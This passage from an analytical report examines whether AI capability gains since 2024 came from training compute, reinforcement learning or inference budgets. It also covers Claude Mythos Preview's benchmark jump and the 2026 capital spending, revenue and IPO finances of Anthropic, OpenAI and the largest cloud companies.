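| 10²⁴ | 41 billion | 4 trillion | 0.221 | 1.911 |
| 10²⁵ | 117 billion | 14 trillion | 0.155 | 1.845 |
| 10²⁶ | 330 billion | 50 trillion | 0.109 | 1.799 |
| 10²⁷ | 935 billion | 178 trillion | 0.077 | 1.767 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the avoidable error, because 10^−0.154 is 0.70. The total error falls by only 2.5% from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The 30% figure depends on the fitted constants. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same data in 2024 and got exponents close to 0.35 and 0.37, which would mean a tenfold increase removes about 34% of the avoidable error.

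The formula covers only pretraining and predicts a model's error on text. It doesn't predict how many mathematics problems the model will solve, so any link between lower error and higher test scores has to be established by observation.

### Why steady growth gives a straight line

Suppose that compute grows by a factor g every year, so that C = C₀gᵗ after t years. The avoidable error is then proportional to g^(−0.154t). With g = 5, it falls by 22% every year, because the exponential growth of compute offsets the diminishing returns of the power law. Progress is smooth as long as developers can keep spending far more each year to get the same proportional improvement.

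The slope of that line is 0.154 × ln g, where g is the factor by which compute grows each year. It doesn't depend on the date or on how much compute is already in use. A one-off increase, such as a company building a single giant model, shifts the line without making it steeper. To double the slope, developers would have to square g, raising growth from five times a year to 25 times.

The same reasoning applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) if each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of points. The index's growth sped up by a factor of about 1.85 to 2.2 in 2024, depending on the baseline. For training compute alone to cause that, its growth would have had to rise from fivefold a year to between 20-fold and 35-fold. The required rise is even larger after accounting for the earlier progress that came from better methods, because compute was then adding fewer points a year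 and would still have to explain the whole speed-up.

If AI performance follows a power law in compute, a lasting break in the trend requires either faster compute growth or a change in the law itself, which could happen if developers find a kind of training with better returns.

### When each input changed pace

The data do not show such a rise in the growth of training compute. Epoch AI looked for changes in the growth rate using data up to May 2024, about a month after the best-fitting date for the break in the ECI. Training compute for the ten largest language models at each date grew by a factor of 5.0 a year after mid-2020, with a 90% interval from 3.1 to 7.3. For a wider set of notable models, neither a sudden break nor a gradual acceleration fit the data reliably better than plain exponential growth, though Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration.

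Individual models fit this trend. GPT-3, from May 2020, took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Growth of four to five times a year from there would give 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵. The largest training run in Epoch AI's published findings is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew by an average of 4.3 times a year.

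Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) includes a note that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. The steady trend is therefore well supported for the years before the break and for some months after it, but much less so for 2026.

Growth in the supply of new AI chips slowed after 2023. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

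| Input | Before the break | After the break |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | About 5 times a year | About 5 times a year, with little data after early 2025 |
| Computing power of new chips sold | About 6 times a year (2023) | 2.5 times a year |
| Performance per dollar of new chips | Up 6% a year to mid-2024 | Roughly doubling each year |
| Compute for RL | Very little | About ten times more from o1 to o3 |

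Chip supply could still have played a part, because chips affect models only after a delay. Epoch AI's reference case assumes one quarter between sale and operation, and researchers then need months to run experiments and train models. According to the older figures in Epoch AI's chip data, buyers received computing power equal to about 90,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022 and 530,000 in the last quarter of 2023. Much of that surge would have become useful in 2024, while developers were working on the first reasoning models, and it may well have made those experiments practical. But chip supply does not easily explain the faster pace that followed, because the ECI kept rising at the same rate in 2025 and 2026, when supply was growing far more slowly.

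Blackwell chips offered better value but came too late to start the break. They first appear in Epoch AI's sales data in the last quarter of 2024, after OpenAI released o1-preview. They may have helped developers keep up the new pace.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's two main releases of 2025 make it unusually easy to distinguish the size of pretraining from the rate of progress. GPT-4.5, released in February, relied on a very large pretraining run, though OpenAI has not published how much compute it used. Redwood Research described it as perhaps the only model with solidly ten times more effective compute than its predecessors. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. Ten times GPT-4's effective compute would equal about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at GPT-4's efficiency.

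GPT-5 followed in August. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and by Transformer's calculation, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI instead used less pretraining compute than it had for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still scored about 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the ECI. Even at the faster pace, a gain of that size would take nearly a year, and it came in less than six months.

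One reason for the smaller run was a shortage of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve users and run experiments. The pattern of increasing compute a hundredfold every two years, or tenfold every year, was hard to continue in any case.

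The other reason was that OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning on a smaller model offered comparable gains for a fraction of the cost. You thinks OpenAI regarded GPT-4.5, its largest run, as worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up".

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute was equivalent to 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 1.7 million H100s could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use about 5% of that. The largest training run has become a poor guide to a developer's total compute use, as most of the remaining compute goes to experiments, RL and answering users.

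### Compute for reinforcement learning and for answers

Compute for reinforcement learning (RL) grew from a very low base. OpenAI reported that o3 used about ten times as much RL compute as o1. Redwood Research attributes most of the improvement from o1 to o3 to RL, partly because their pretrained base models were probably similar. It guesses that o3's RL run needed about as much chip time as GPT-4's pretraining.

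Increasing RL compute from a low base has a large effect on the model but adds little to total training compute. Suppose that pretraining uses 100 units of compute and RL uses 1. Ten times more RL raises the total from 101 to 110, an increase of 9%. Pretraining compute, growing fivefold a year, would take almost a year and a half to grow by the same factor of ten. Total training compute can therefore grow steadily even if capability departs from its trend.

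Developers also increased the compute models use for each answer. Reasoning models usually do better on hard problems when they can write out more intermediate steps. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compiles current and past prices for running benchmarks and concludes that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. Over the same period, the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year for frontier models on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

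Both findings can hold because developers used much of the saving to get higher scores. A benchmark record from 2025 may combine a better model with a larger budget per question, while a record from 2023 comes from a model that answered almost immediately. An index such as the ECI combines the two effects because it is based on scores, without adjusting for cost. Part of the break in its trend in 2024 reflects users' new option to pay for longer thinking. Nobody has published a version of the ECI at constant cost per question, which would show how much.

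According to a November 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Raw computing capacity measures only arithmetic operations, but running agents also depends on memory and the connections between chips.

### Whether the gain is temporary

Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, it can't grow faster than the whole training budget for long. In the example above, the first tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 101 units to 110, the next raises it to 200, and the one after that raises it to 1,100.

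The philosopher Toby Ord has made this argument in a series of essays on AI and compute. He thinks that much of the recent improvement came from scaling up RL and inference when both were cheap, and that further steps of the same size are now very expensive. He also stresses that a developer pays for training once, but someone pays for long reasoning every time the model answers, so an ability that depends on it stays expensive to use. If Ord is right, the steeper line since 2024 came from a one-time shift, and progress should slow when the shift is complete.

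How soon that would happen depends on how much further RL compute can grow. Redwood Research estimated in May 2025 that AI companies could use about 30 times more RL compute than was used for o3. That is about one and a half tenfold increases, or one to two generations of models at OpenAI's pace. Redwood expected returns on RL to hold up fairly smoothly for another two or three tenfold increases, so its lower estimate reflected the supply of compute. A shortage of suitable training tasks could also slow RL down.

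Epoch AI's researchers agree with an important part of the argument, but they expect pretraining to grow again. Late in 2025, Transformer reported that they thought post-training, the stage that includes RL, could probably not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year. They attributed the pause in pretraining largely to a temporary shortage of chips and data centres, and they expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. On this account, growth in pretraining resumes at about the time that the easy gains from RL run out.

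According to Epoch AI's 2026 analysis, OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute was still on course to grow about fourfold that year. Epoch AI expects growth to slow once the two companies are using most of the world's supply, but it sees no reason for AI progress to stop suddenly at that point, because the stock of chips would continue to grow, the chips would improve, and researchers can make progress with a fixed amount of compute.

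The pace has held so far. Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, at 166 on the ECI in September 2026, about 3.5 points above Claude Fable 5's June record. That gain matches the rate since 2024 and ended the summer's pause in new records. By then, two years had passed since the first reasoning models, and Redwood Research's one and a half steps should have been nearly used up.

This is evidence against an early slowdown, but weaker evidence against Ord's account of what caused the gains. New, larger pretraining runs may have come in time to replace RL's contribution, as Epoch AI's researchers expected. Separating the effects of pretraining and RL would require knowing how much compute each model used for each, which the companies no longer publish.

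### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to it because it is skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model is the most useful single test of whether compute still produces sudden gains, because its scores jumped by a large amount and there are signs that its training run was unusually large.

The evidence for the jump comes from the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. Anthropic built its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It then drew two joined lines through its record-setting models and divided the later line's slope by the earlier line's. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three models Anthropic chose as the point where the lines meet.

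*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the result, gives the slopes behind that range. If the bend is placed at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it is placed at Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Mythos Preview, the pace rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The higher figure depends almost entirely on the last two models, and the "eight months" in the title comes from multiplying two months by 4.28. The essay also gives an estimate based on the scores in Anthropic's chart, a gain of about 8 points, or six months of progress at the old rate.

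The distance from the old trend line is a more stable measure. According to comments on the essay, Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above that line. At 15.7 points a year, that puts the model a little over four months ahead of the trend.

Even that distance is uncertain. Anthropic says that its greatest source of doubt is the choice of benchmarks, and that few of its tests are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. The jump nearly disappears on the public index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites an outside conversion that puts Mythos Preview at about 161 on that index, though he has heard this is slightly too high. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was at about 159.5 on that date, and other record-setting models have been up to 2.2 points off the line. Todd's best guess is that the results differ because Anthropic's index has more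 programming and agent tasks, while the public one depends more on mathematics at its upper end. Anthropic had also been behind on the public index, so part of its jump may have been catching up with competitors.

Anthropic gives no compute figure in its discussion of the jump. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research speculated, based on the company's total supply of chips, that it trained Mythos Preview with about 10²⁷ FLOP. The calculation in the table at the start of this section uses a similar method and gives 1.3 × 10²⁷, so the two estimates are not independent. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-3 would give 1.0 × 10²⁷ for April 2026, and fivefold growth would give almost four times as much. If Greenblatt is right, the Mythos Preview training run was normal or slightly small for the field as a whole.

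It may still have been a large step for Anthropic. Todd notes that the model costs about five times as much to use, which suggests that it is about five times as large, although a price can also reflect scarce chips. The best non-reasoning models gained 6.4 ECI points a year while training compute grew fivefold a year. By a rough calculation, an extra fivefold increase in compute is therefore worth at most 6.4 points, and less after subtracting the gains from better methods. Anthropic's scale is not identical to the public one, but 6.4 is close enough to 5.8 that a single large training run could account for much of the jump.

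Anthropic instead attributes the gains it can identify to human research, and says it interviewed the people involved to check that AI models had given no significant help. It withholds the details of the advance as "research-sensitive" and acknowledges that this is the part of its case it is least able to support in public. Anthropic thus answers the question of whether AI caused the acceleration, but reveals much less about the role of compute, because researchers who find a better method often use it in a larger run, which makes the two contributions hard to separate.

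Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend line. This is weak evidence against a general research advance, which should eventually improve the company's smaller models too. The benefit of size, by contrast, is limited to the large model. However, Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 before its researchers could apply what they had learned. Todd thinks the most plausible explanations for Mythos Preview's result are a fluke and an unusually large training run, and neither would change the pace of progress. On the public index, the record was still rising at its old pace when Claude Fable 5 came out in June.

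## How much money is going in, and how long it can grow

About three quarters of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending, so the trend can last only while spending keeps rising each year. So far it has, and Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which run the largest data centres, plan almost three times as much capital spending for 2026 as they spent in 2024. Most of that money pays for chips and buildings that did not contribute to the faster progress of 2024. If training costs kept growing at this rate, they would become unaffordable before long, even if investors stayed enthusiastic.

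### Where a dollar goes

Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as a company must before selling shares to the US public. The accounts make it possible to see how a leading AI developer uses each dollar it receives from customers. The table builds on the breakdown in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) and covers the first half of 2026, when Anthropic took in $16.3 billion. The last row covers its remaining operating costs.

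| Use | Amount | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to serve paying customers | $2.4 billion | 15 cents |
| Compute for training, research and internal use | At least $5.9 billion | 36 cents |
| Partner fees and marketing | About $3.1 billion | 19 cents |
| Staff and everything else | About $5.6 billion | 34 cents |

The total is $1.04 because Anthropic made a small operating loss. Its net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. As Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains, investors hold notes that they can swap for Anthropic shares, and accounting rules require the company to record a loss when those notes gain value.

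Most of the money spent on compute goes to cloud companies and chip suppliers. Some of it returns to the companies that invested it, because Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. They also resell its models and compete with it. The cloud companies then buy equipment. About 65% of what Alphabet, Google's owner, spent on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking, and the rest went to data centres.

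Very little of the original dollar pays for the final training run of any one model. The hypothetical 2026 run in the previous section used 200,000 H100 chips for three months, or about 440 million chip-hours. At roughly $2 per chip-hour, the rental price Todd gave in spring 2026, the run would cost just under $0.9 billion. That is a tenth of Anthropic's compute bill for the half-year, five cents per dollar of revenue, and about 0.1% of what the four largest spenders plan to spend in 2026. The run is a guess, and Anthropic may pay less than the market rent, but the fraction would still be small at twice the price.

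Epoch AI found that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent only a small share of their R&D compute on final training runs. A frontier company has many plausible research directions and has to pay for experiments to find out which ones work. OpenAI's R&D compute cost about $5 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI gives a projection of $9 billion for 2025.

A developer can therefore make its largest training run several times larger without spending more, by taking compute from experiments. If total spending slowed, the largest runs might keep growing for a while, which would hide the slowdown.

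### Capital spending since 2024

The most recent quarterly figures come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) and from a Financial Times report that Finance.ua relayed in *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after running costs and capital spending.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
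|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $720–740 billion | −$26 billion |

The companies publish these numbers themselves, and auditors normally check only the annual ones. Definitions also vary a little. For example, the Financial Times total of $207 billion for the quarter leaves out some of Amazon's leases.

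Fitzgerald puts spending in the third quarter of 2026 at 84% of what the four companies spent in all of 2024, which implies about $250 billion for 2024, or an average of $62 billion a quarter. By the third quarter of 2025, quarterly spending was about $114 billion. His growth rates and year-to-date total imply roughly $133 billion, $172 billion and $210 billion for the first three quarters of 2026. From 2024 to 2026, annual spending will have grown about 2.9-fold, or 1.7-fold a year.

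The totals are an imperfect measure of investment in AI. They include Amazon's spending on warehouses and delivery vans, and its cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion. The totals also leave out much rented capacity and all other companies, such as SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and plans to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027.

This spending cut the companies' combined twelve-month free cash flow from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, so they have turned to lenders and shareholders. The four companies and the software company Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion.

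Managers have told investors to expect higher spending in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely, and Bank of America forecasts $1.16 trillion for the largest cloud companies, with free cash flow of about −$163 billion. These totals are 1.4 to 1.6 times the 2026 level. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power as the year before, and chips keep their share of the spending, the supply of new compute in 2027 would be 2 to 2.5 times that of 2026.

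### Revenue and financing at OpenAI and Anthropic

Reports about the two companies mix audited accounts with statements by executives and remarks from unnamed people, and several widely quoted figures for OpenAI are annualised revenue. Annualised revenue projects sales from a short period over twelve months, so it is not money the company has earned.

| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revenue, 2023, 2024 and 2025 | $41 million, $386 million, $4.59 billion | Annual accounts in a US filing, which require an audit |
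| Anthropic revenue, first three quarters of 2026 | $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion, $17 billion | Same filing as amended, but interim figures |
| OpenAI revenue and operating loss, 2025 | $13.1 billion and $20.9 billion | Audited, but leaked and not filed |
| OpenAI annualised revenue, end of September 2026 | Close to $50 billion | Stated by its finance chief |
| OpenAI cash and investments, end of September 2026 | More than $130 billion | Stated by the company |
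| OpenAI annualised revenue, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI revenue and cash use, all of 2026 | About $35 billion and $45 billion | Press reports of internal forecasts |

The Anthropic figures come from its filings, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026) and Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the leaked OpenAI accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs that year went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

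Anthropic and OpenAI account for some sales through partners differently, so their revenue figures are not directly comparable. When a customer buys Claude through some cloud marketplaces, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales. onvista's *OpenAI* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue would be $61–63 billion if it included sales on other companies' platforms, compared with a little over $80 billion for Anthropic.

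Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026 raised $81 billion, the most in history. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, reports that the shares fell below their offer price at one point and then recovered to 45% above it. The press gave two valuations for Anthropic at the top of the planned price range. One was $1.02 trillion, based on the shares in existence after the sale. The other was $1.40 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which also counts shares that the company may still have to issue.

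The Straits Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI files for IPO after Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO on 8 June. OpenAI has since put off the listing until 2027 or later. Its last completed funding round valued it at $852 billion. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI has since sought $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had found $11 billion by early December.

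### Whether capital leads or follows capability

Investors pay for abilities that models don't have yet. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months before using it, and Epoch AI puts the construction time of a gigawatt-scale data centre at about two years. But much of the money now in the headlines has not yet been spent, and the models that made Anthropic famous cost a small part of what investors have given it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion before its offering and still held $131 billion.

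Revenue follows capability fairly quickly. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. The acceleration came after the 2024 break in the capability indexes. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, then barely grew in October and November. The Wall Street Journal's sources attribute the lull largely to the weak reception of OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2, and put November's figure nearly 20% below the company's outlook.

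Anthropic's accounts give a cleaner test, because its supply of compute was roughly fixed in the short run. Its revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic attributes this to having bought the capacity long before demand surged. Customers were paying for better models or had found new uses for them, and an increase in capacity cannot explain that fivefold rise.

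Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute has since fallen. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) implies that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, up from about $5.6 billion in the second, if one divides revenue by the published ratio. Revenue rose by less than half, so each dollar of compute brought in about $1.70. Anthropic's operating margin fell to −3%, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The company had warned that new hardware would arrive before the revenue to pay for it.

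Investment and AI capability therefore reinforce each other, but with a delay. Better models bring in revenue, revenue and the hope of more attract investment, and the investment becomes usable compute one to two years later. The investment boom is very unlikely to have caused the faster pace in 2024, because most of the boom came afterwards and spending in 2024 paid largely for data centres that opened later. The boom may well explain why developers could keep up that pace in 2025 and 2026.

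### What a slowdown would do

At Epoch AI's rates, training costs growing 3.5 times a year and performance per dollar growing 1.49 times give about 5.2 times more compute a year. Suppose that cost growth falls to 1.3 times a year, a rate that a large, mature industry might manage, while chips keep improving as before:

1.3 × 1.49 ≈ 1.9 times a year

The rates for cost and for performance per dollar cover different periods, so both results are illustrations and not measurements.

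| | Cost grows 3.5 times a year | Cost grows 1.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute per year | 5.2 times | 1.9 times |
| Time for tenfold growth | 1.4 years | 3.5 years |
| Growth over four years | About 740 times | About 14 times |
| Cost of a $0.9 billion run after four years | About $130 billion | About $2.5 billion |

The last row is the reason to expect a slowdown eventually. If costs keep growing 3.5-fold, a single training run in 2030 would cost as much as OpenAI's entire reserves in September 2026. At 1.3-fold growth, the cost would stay trivial for companies of this size, so the actual rate will probably be in between. Even if budgets stopped growing, compute would grow by 49% a year as long as chips kept improving.

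Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what slower growth would do to METR's time horizon. Their model begins with two relations:

Y = F(A × C)

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and E is the compute for experiments. A measures how much better methods multiply the value of training compute. λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up the search for methods, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If training and experiments keep their shares of total R&D compute, and F is a power law, these combine into one equation:

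growth rate of Y = c × growth rate of total R&D compute

The constant c equals γ(1 + λ/β), where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. In this model, slower compute growth reduces progress in two ways, because developers train smaller models than they otherwise would and run fewer of the experiments that produce better methods. If compute growth halves, the growth of the time horizon also halves.

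In the example above, growth falls from 5.2 to 1.9 times a year, which on a logarithmic scale is 40% of the old rate. If R&D compute slowed in the same proportion, a time horizon that had doubled every four months would double every ten months.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, as the press reported them in 2025, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. The slowdown would delay an AI system that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and one that completes them 80% of the time by seven years. The delay is longer for more distant milestones because more of the remaining progress takes place after the slowdown begins.

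To check their model, the three researchers compared language models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where the training methods were nearly the same. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A single slope for all 30 data points accounted for 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95% after they corrected for the unusual ratio of text to parameters. The line flattened a little for the largest models, and they do not consider the evidence decisive.

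A bigger problem is the model's assumption that time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. METR's doubling time became shorter in 2024, while the compute in the largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year. If that break was real, something besides the amount of compute changed the pace, and c was not constant. The model also leaves out researchers' labour, human or artificial, so it rules out by assumption the possibility that AI systems do enough research to make up for scarce chips. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, gives a milder forecast, in which limits on compute slow the trend "somewhat" and more work on algorithms makes up part of the difference. Because c may already have changed once, it is much safer to conclude that scarcer compute would cause a delay than that the delay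 would be as long as seven years.

Spending has not slowed yet at the two leading developers. According to You's analysis, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple the year before. Anthropic is contracted to pay at least $70.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2027, about 1.8 times its current annual rate. It will probably buy more than this, but another fourfold increase would require many new contracts or a much faster build-out.

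### What money cannot buy quickly

Chip rental prices suggest that supply was the tighter limit in 2026. The price of computing power usually falls by about 30% a year as chips improve, but Todd found that it had risen by 30% in the four months before his spring analysis. Anthropic told investors that its customers had consistently wanted more compute than it had, and that emergency purchases cost more per unit. Microsoft had the money to spend, but in October it cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late with data-centre capacity.

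Electricity is one cause of such delays. A gigawatt data centre needs about as much power as a million US homes, according to Epoch AI, and the largest sites are now close to a gigawatt. A site needs both generating capacity and a connection to the grid, which may require new lines and substations. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates US electricity transmission, ordered all six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Some developers want their own power stations. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had made a $3.4 billion deal for gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not verify this.

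TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the fast memory that surrounds them. New factories for either take years to build and equip. A memory shortage delays finished AI chips even when there are plenty of processors. TSMC, Micron, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were among the business partners that bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside its public offering, so the suppliers of the scarce parts now have a financial stake in a customer's success.

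In 2024, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI concluded in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. They identified power and chip manufacturing as the tightest constraints, and expected a single site to have between one and five gigawatts of power by then. It was unclear whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed.

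Spending and power have both kept up so far. Four companies will spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, and the largest sites are close to the lower end of the study's power range four years early. But computing capacity is still far short of what a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need. Finishing that run in 100 days, at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, would take about 58 million H100s. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million.

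If the largest site keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will reach 58 million around the end of 2029. But Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028. If nothing larger opens first, growth until then will be only about 2.2-fold a year, and at that pace the largest site would reach 58 million in mid-2031. Developers could do the run sooner by splitting it between sites or using lower precision. The 2024 forecast still looks possible, but it requires a faster build-out after 2028 than the known plans imply.

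### Railways, telecoms and data centres

The spending is already large relative to the economy by historical standards. The four companies plan to spend about 2.3% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in 2026, assuming GDP of roughly $32 trillion, up from about 0.9% in 2024. That share is about twice the peak of US telecom investment, which was a little over 1% of GDP in 2000, and a third of the peak of Britain's railway mania, when railway investment reached around 7% of the country's GDP in 1847 by common estimates. Bank of America's forecast for 2027 would raise AI spending to about 3.5% of US GDP.

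The comparison is rough because some of the data centres are outside the United States, and because the four companies' figures include spending unrelated to AI but exclude spending by other large investors.

What the money buys may matter more. Railway embankments and buried fibre stay useful for decades, and after the crashes new owners bought both cheaply and used them. Alphabet estimates the useful life of its servers at six years. If all four companies divide their spending as Alphabet does, about $475 billion of the 2026 total will go on equipment with a life that short. Replacing it would cost nearly $80 billion a year, and equipment bought in 2027 and later would add to that. If the AI boom stopped, the buildings, power lines and grid connections would have lasting value, but the chips would be worth much less within a few years.

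### The bubble argument

Those who see a bubble point first to the gap between spending commitments and revenue. OpenAI has committed to spend around $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade. onvista calculates that OpenAI's revenue from 2027 to 2030 would total $746 billion if it tripled to $105 billion in 2027 and then grew by 40% a year. Its computing commitments would use all of that, leaving only its existing cash for staff and other expenses. If revenue only doubled to $70 billion in 2027 and then grew by 40% a year, the four-year total would be about $500 billion. To reach $105 billion in 2027, revenue would have to average twice November's annualised rate throughout the year, and it had not grown for two months.

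Anthropic also depends on growth. Its purchase commitments and leases total $900.9 billion, although some run until 2045 and it can cancel others. Its revenue rose by about 145% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by 47% the following quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for what the company has ordered, and raises the possibility that demand for its programming tools is nearly saturated.

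Critics also object to the circular flow of money. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft invest in AI developers who spend the money on the investors' chips and data centres, which makes demand look stronger than it would with outside customers alone. Telecom equipment makers did something similar in the 1990s when they lent customers money to buy their products. The older businesses that pay for the build-out are also weakening. *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Alphabet's advertising sales grew at their slowest rate in five quarters, partly because AI answers are less profitable than ordinary search results. The big technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after the third-quarter reports.

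The counterargument is that customers outside the circle are paying enough to cover the cost of serving them. Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of running its models for customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier, and it made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with it. In the third quarter, cloud sales grew by 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 39% at Amazon, and more than doubled at Google. The biggest spenders also have very profitable businesses to fall back on, unlike most telecom start-ups of the 1990s. AI developers were still turning customers away in 2026, whereas fibre companies in 2001 had far more capacity than anyone wanted.

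Both sides have a good case because they are talking about different years. The industry's 2026 accounts suggest that there is demand. The contracts for 2028 and beyond make sense only if revenue grows several times larger, and the only evidence for that is the growth so far. OpenAI looks much more exposed than Anthropic, since it loses far more money on less revenue.

### A crash and a halt

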